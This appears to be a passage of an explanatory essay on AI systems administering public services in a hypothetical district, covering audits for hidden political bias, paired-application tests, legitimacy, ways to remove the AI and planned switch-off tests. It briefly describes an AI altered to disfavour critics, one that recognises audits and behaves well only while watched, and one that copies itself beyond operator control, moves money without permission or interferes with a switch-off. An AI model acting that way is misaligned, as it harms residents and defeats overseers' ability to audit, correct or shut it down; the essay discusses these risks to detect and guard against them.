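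The food list would be the easiest place to punish disloyalty. Suppose three in four poor households normally get food, but someone has altered the AI so that only 60% of the governor's equally poor critics do. A critic who got nothing couldn't tell whether her criticism was the reason, since a quarter of other poor households got nothing either. An auditor who checked 20 critics might find 12 on the list instead of the expected 15, but even without bias she would find 12 or fewer about one time in ten. If she checked 100, she might find 60 instead of 75, and a result that low would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times. She could catch the bias only if she knew who the critics were and could see enough of their applications.

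The auditor could submit the same application to an AI twice, changing only the applicant's politics, and compare the answers. This would be harder with a corrupt official, who would remember the first application. But the test would fail if the AI could recognise it and behave well only while she was watching.

The AI would need other people to use force for it if it were to punish anyone beyond withholding help. It could rule that a family must leave its house, but a police officer would have to evict them. If he thought the ruling was absurd, he could refuse, much as Penda's clinicians ignored nearly a quarter of red alerts. This check would disappear if the government gave the AI armed machines, or if officers lost their jobs for questioning its decisions.

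### Good service and the right to decide

Even if the AI in this district made excellent decisions, residents might not accept its right to make them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that many discussions of AI confuse how well a system performs with whether it is authorised to decide. Social media gave people far more ways to speak and organise, but many still questioned why a few companies should set the rules. Meta, which owns Facebook, created a board to review its decisions about posts. Abiri thinks such a board can make the decisions fairer but can't justify Meta's power to make them.

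Abiri suggests that institutions people already accept should set the rules for an AI, that the AI should give reasons in a form people recognise, and that people should be able to challenge its decisions. In the district, an elected council could decide who should get food first, and a human judge could hear appeals. Some people who lost cases before Taliban judges accepted the rulings because the judges had followed Islamic law, which supports the point about recognisable reasons.

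These measures would make people more willing to obey the AI, but they need not entrench it further if the council could change the rules and the judge could overturn a ruling. Much of the added legitimacy would then belong to the council and the judge, who could keep it after replacing the AI. If the council only approved whatever the company proposed, the company would keep the power and benefit from the council's good name.

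Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They call these systems actors in the sense that they exercise power, for example by screening job applicants and deciding loans, and take no position on whether an AI is conscious or a person. Treating an AI as an actor could help when an outcome can't be traced to any one person's decision, but it could also make it easier for an operator to avoid blame. If Albanians thought Diella made the decisions about tenders, they might ask fewer questions about the agency that built it.

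### What stands in the way

The district's company would be much easier to remove than the Taliban. A government could cancel its contract or seize its computers. The AI would stop if the electricity failed, and if it ran in a foreign data centre, a cut cable would stop it too. An armed group can hold a valley for years with rifles and some local food, while an AI depends on chips that it can't make without people's help.

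The AI's operator could also withdraw it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, its chatbot, with a newer model. Users who were attached to GPT-4o protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. But it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite more protests. Users' attachment to an AI can therefore delay its removal, though perhaps not for long. These users lost a companion or a favourite tool, and could still use other models. People who needed an AI to get food would resist its removal with more reason, and a government would have more cause to listen to them.

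Rival AIs offer some protection if people can switch to them. This works best against an operator that abuses its position, because another company could offer fairer terms. Switching helps less if the underlying model has a hidden aim, since the rival service may use the same model. For example, Penda's clinics and Albania's AI minister are unrelated, but both rely on OpenAI's technology.

The concern is that these protections could weaken one at a time. To save money, a district might let its triage nurses go and then give up its paper records. Later it might let the police act on rulings automatically. The AI could become irreplaceable without anyone intending it. Gratitude, reputation, fear of losing help and lack of alternatives could all keep people relying on it. Lack of alternatives would probably matter most, because it would affect even residents who disliked the AI.

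### Testing the district with a planned switch-off

The simplest way to find out whether the district depends too heavily on its AI is to turn it off for a few days. Suppose its clinics normally see 600 patients a day. If they still see 550 without the AI and treat the most urgent cases first, the government could replace the company without much harm. If they see only 200 and can't find anyone's records, the company is already entrenched, however good its intentions. The district should repeat the test every year or so, because staff who can manage without the AI now may leave or forget how.

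A switch-off tests dependence but not hidden aims, because an AI could run a service smoothly and still favour the governor's friends. The paired applications would be a better test for favouritism. An AI acting on its own account might also copy itself to computers its operator doesn't control, move money without permission or interfere with the switch-off. Any of these would be much more worrying than delays at a clinic.

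How people treat the AI's decisions would also be informative. If clinicians went from fully following a fifth of serious alerts to following nearly all of them, the advice might have improved, or they might have stopped thinking about it. Practice cases with some deliberately wrong alerts would help show which. Appeals raise a similar question. Even the Taliban's appeal judges overturned some verdicts. If the district's human judge reviewed 500 of the AI's rulings and overturned none, either the AI would be far better than the Taliban's judges or the human judge would no longer be checking its work.
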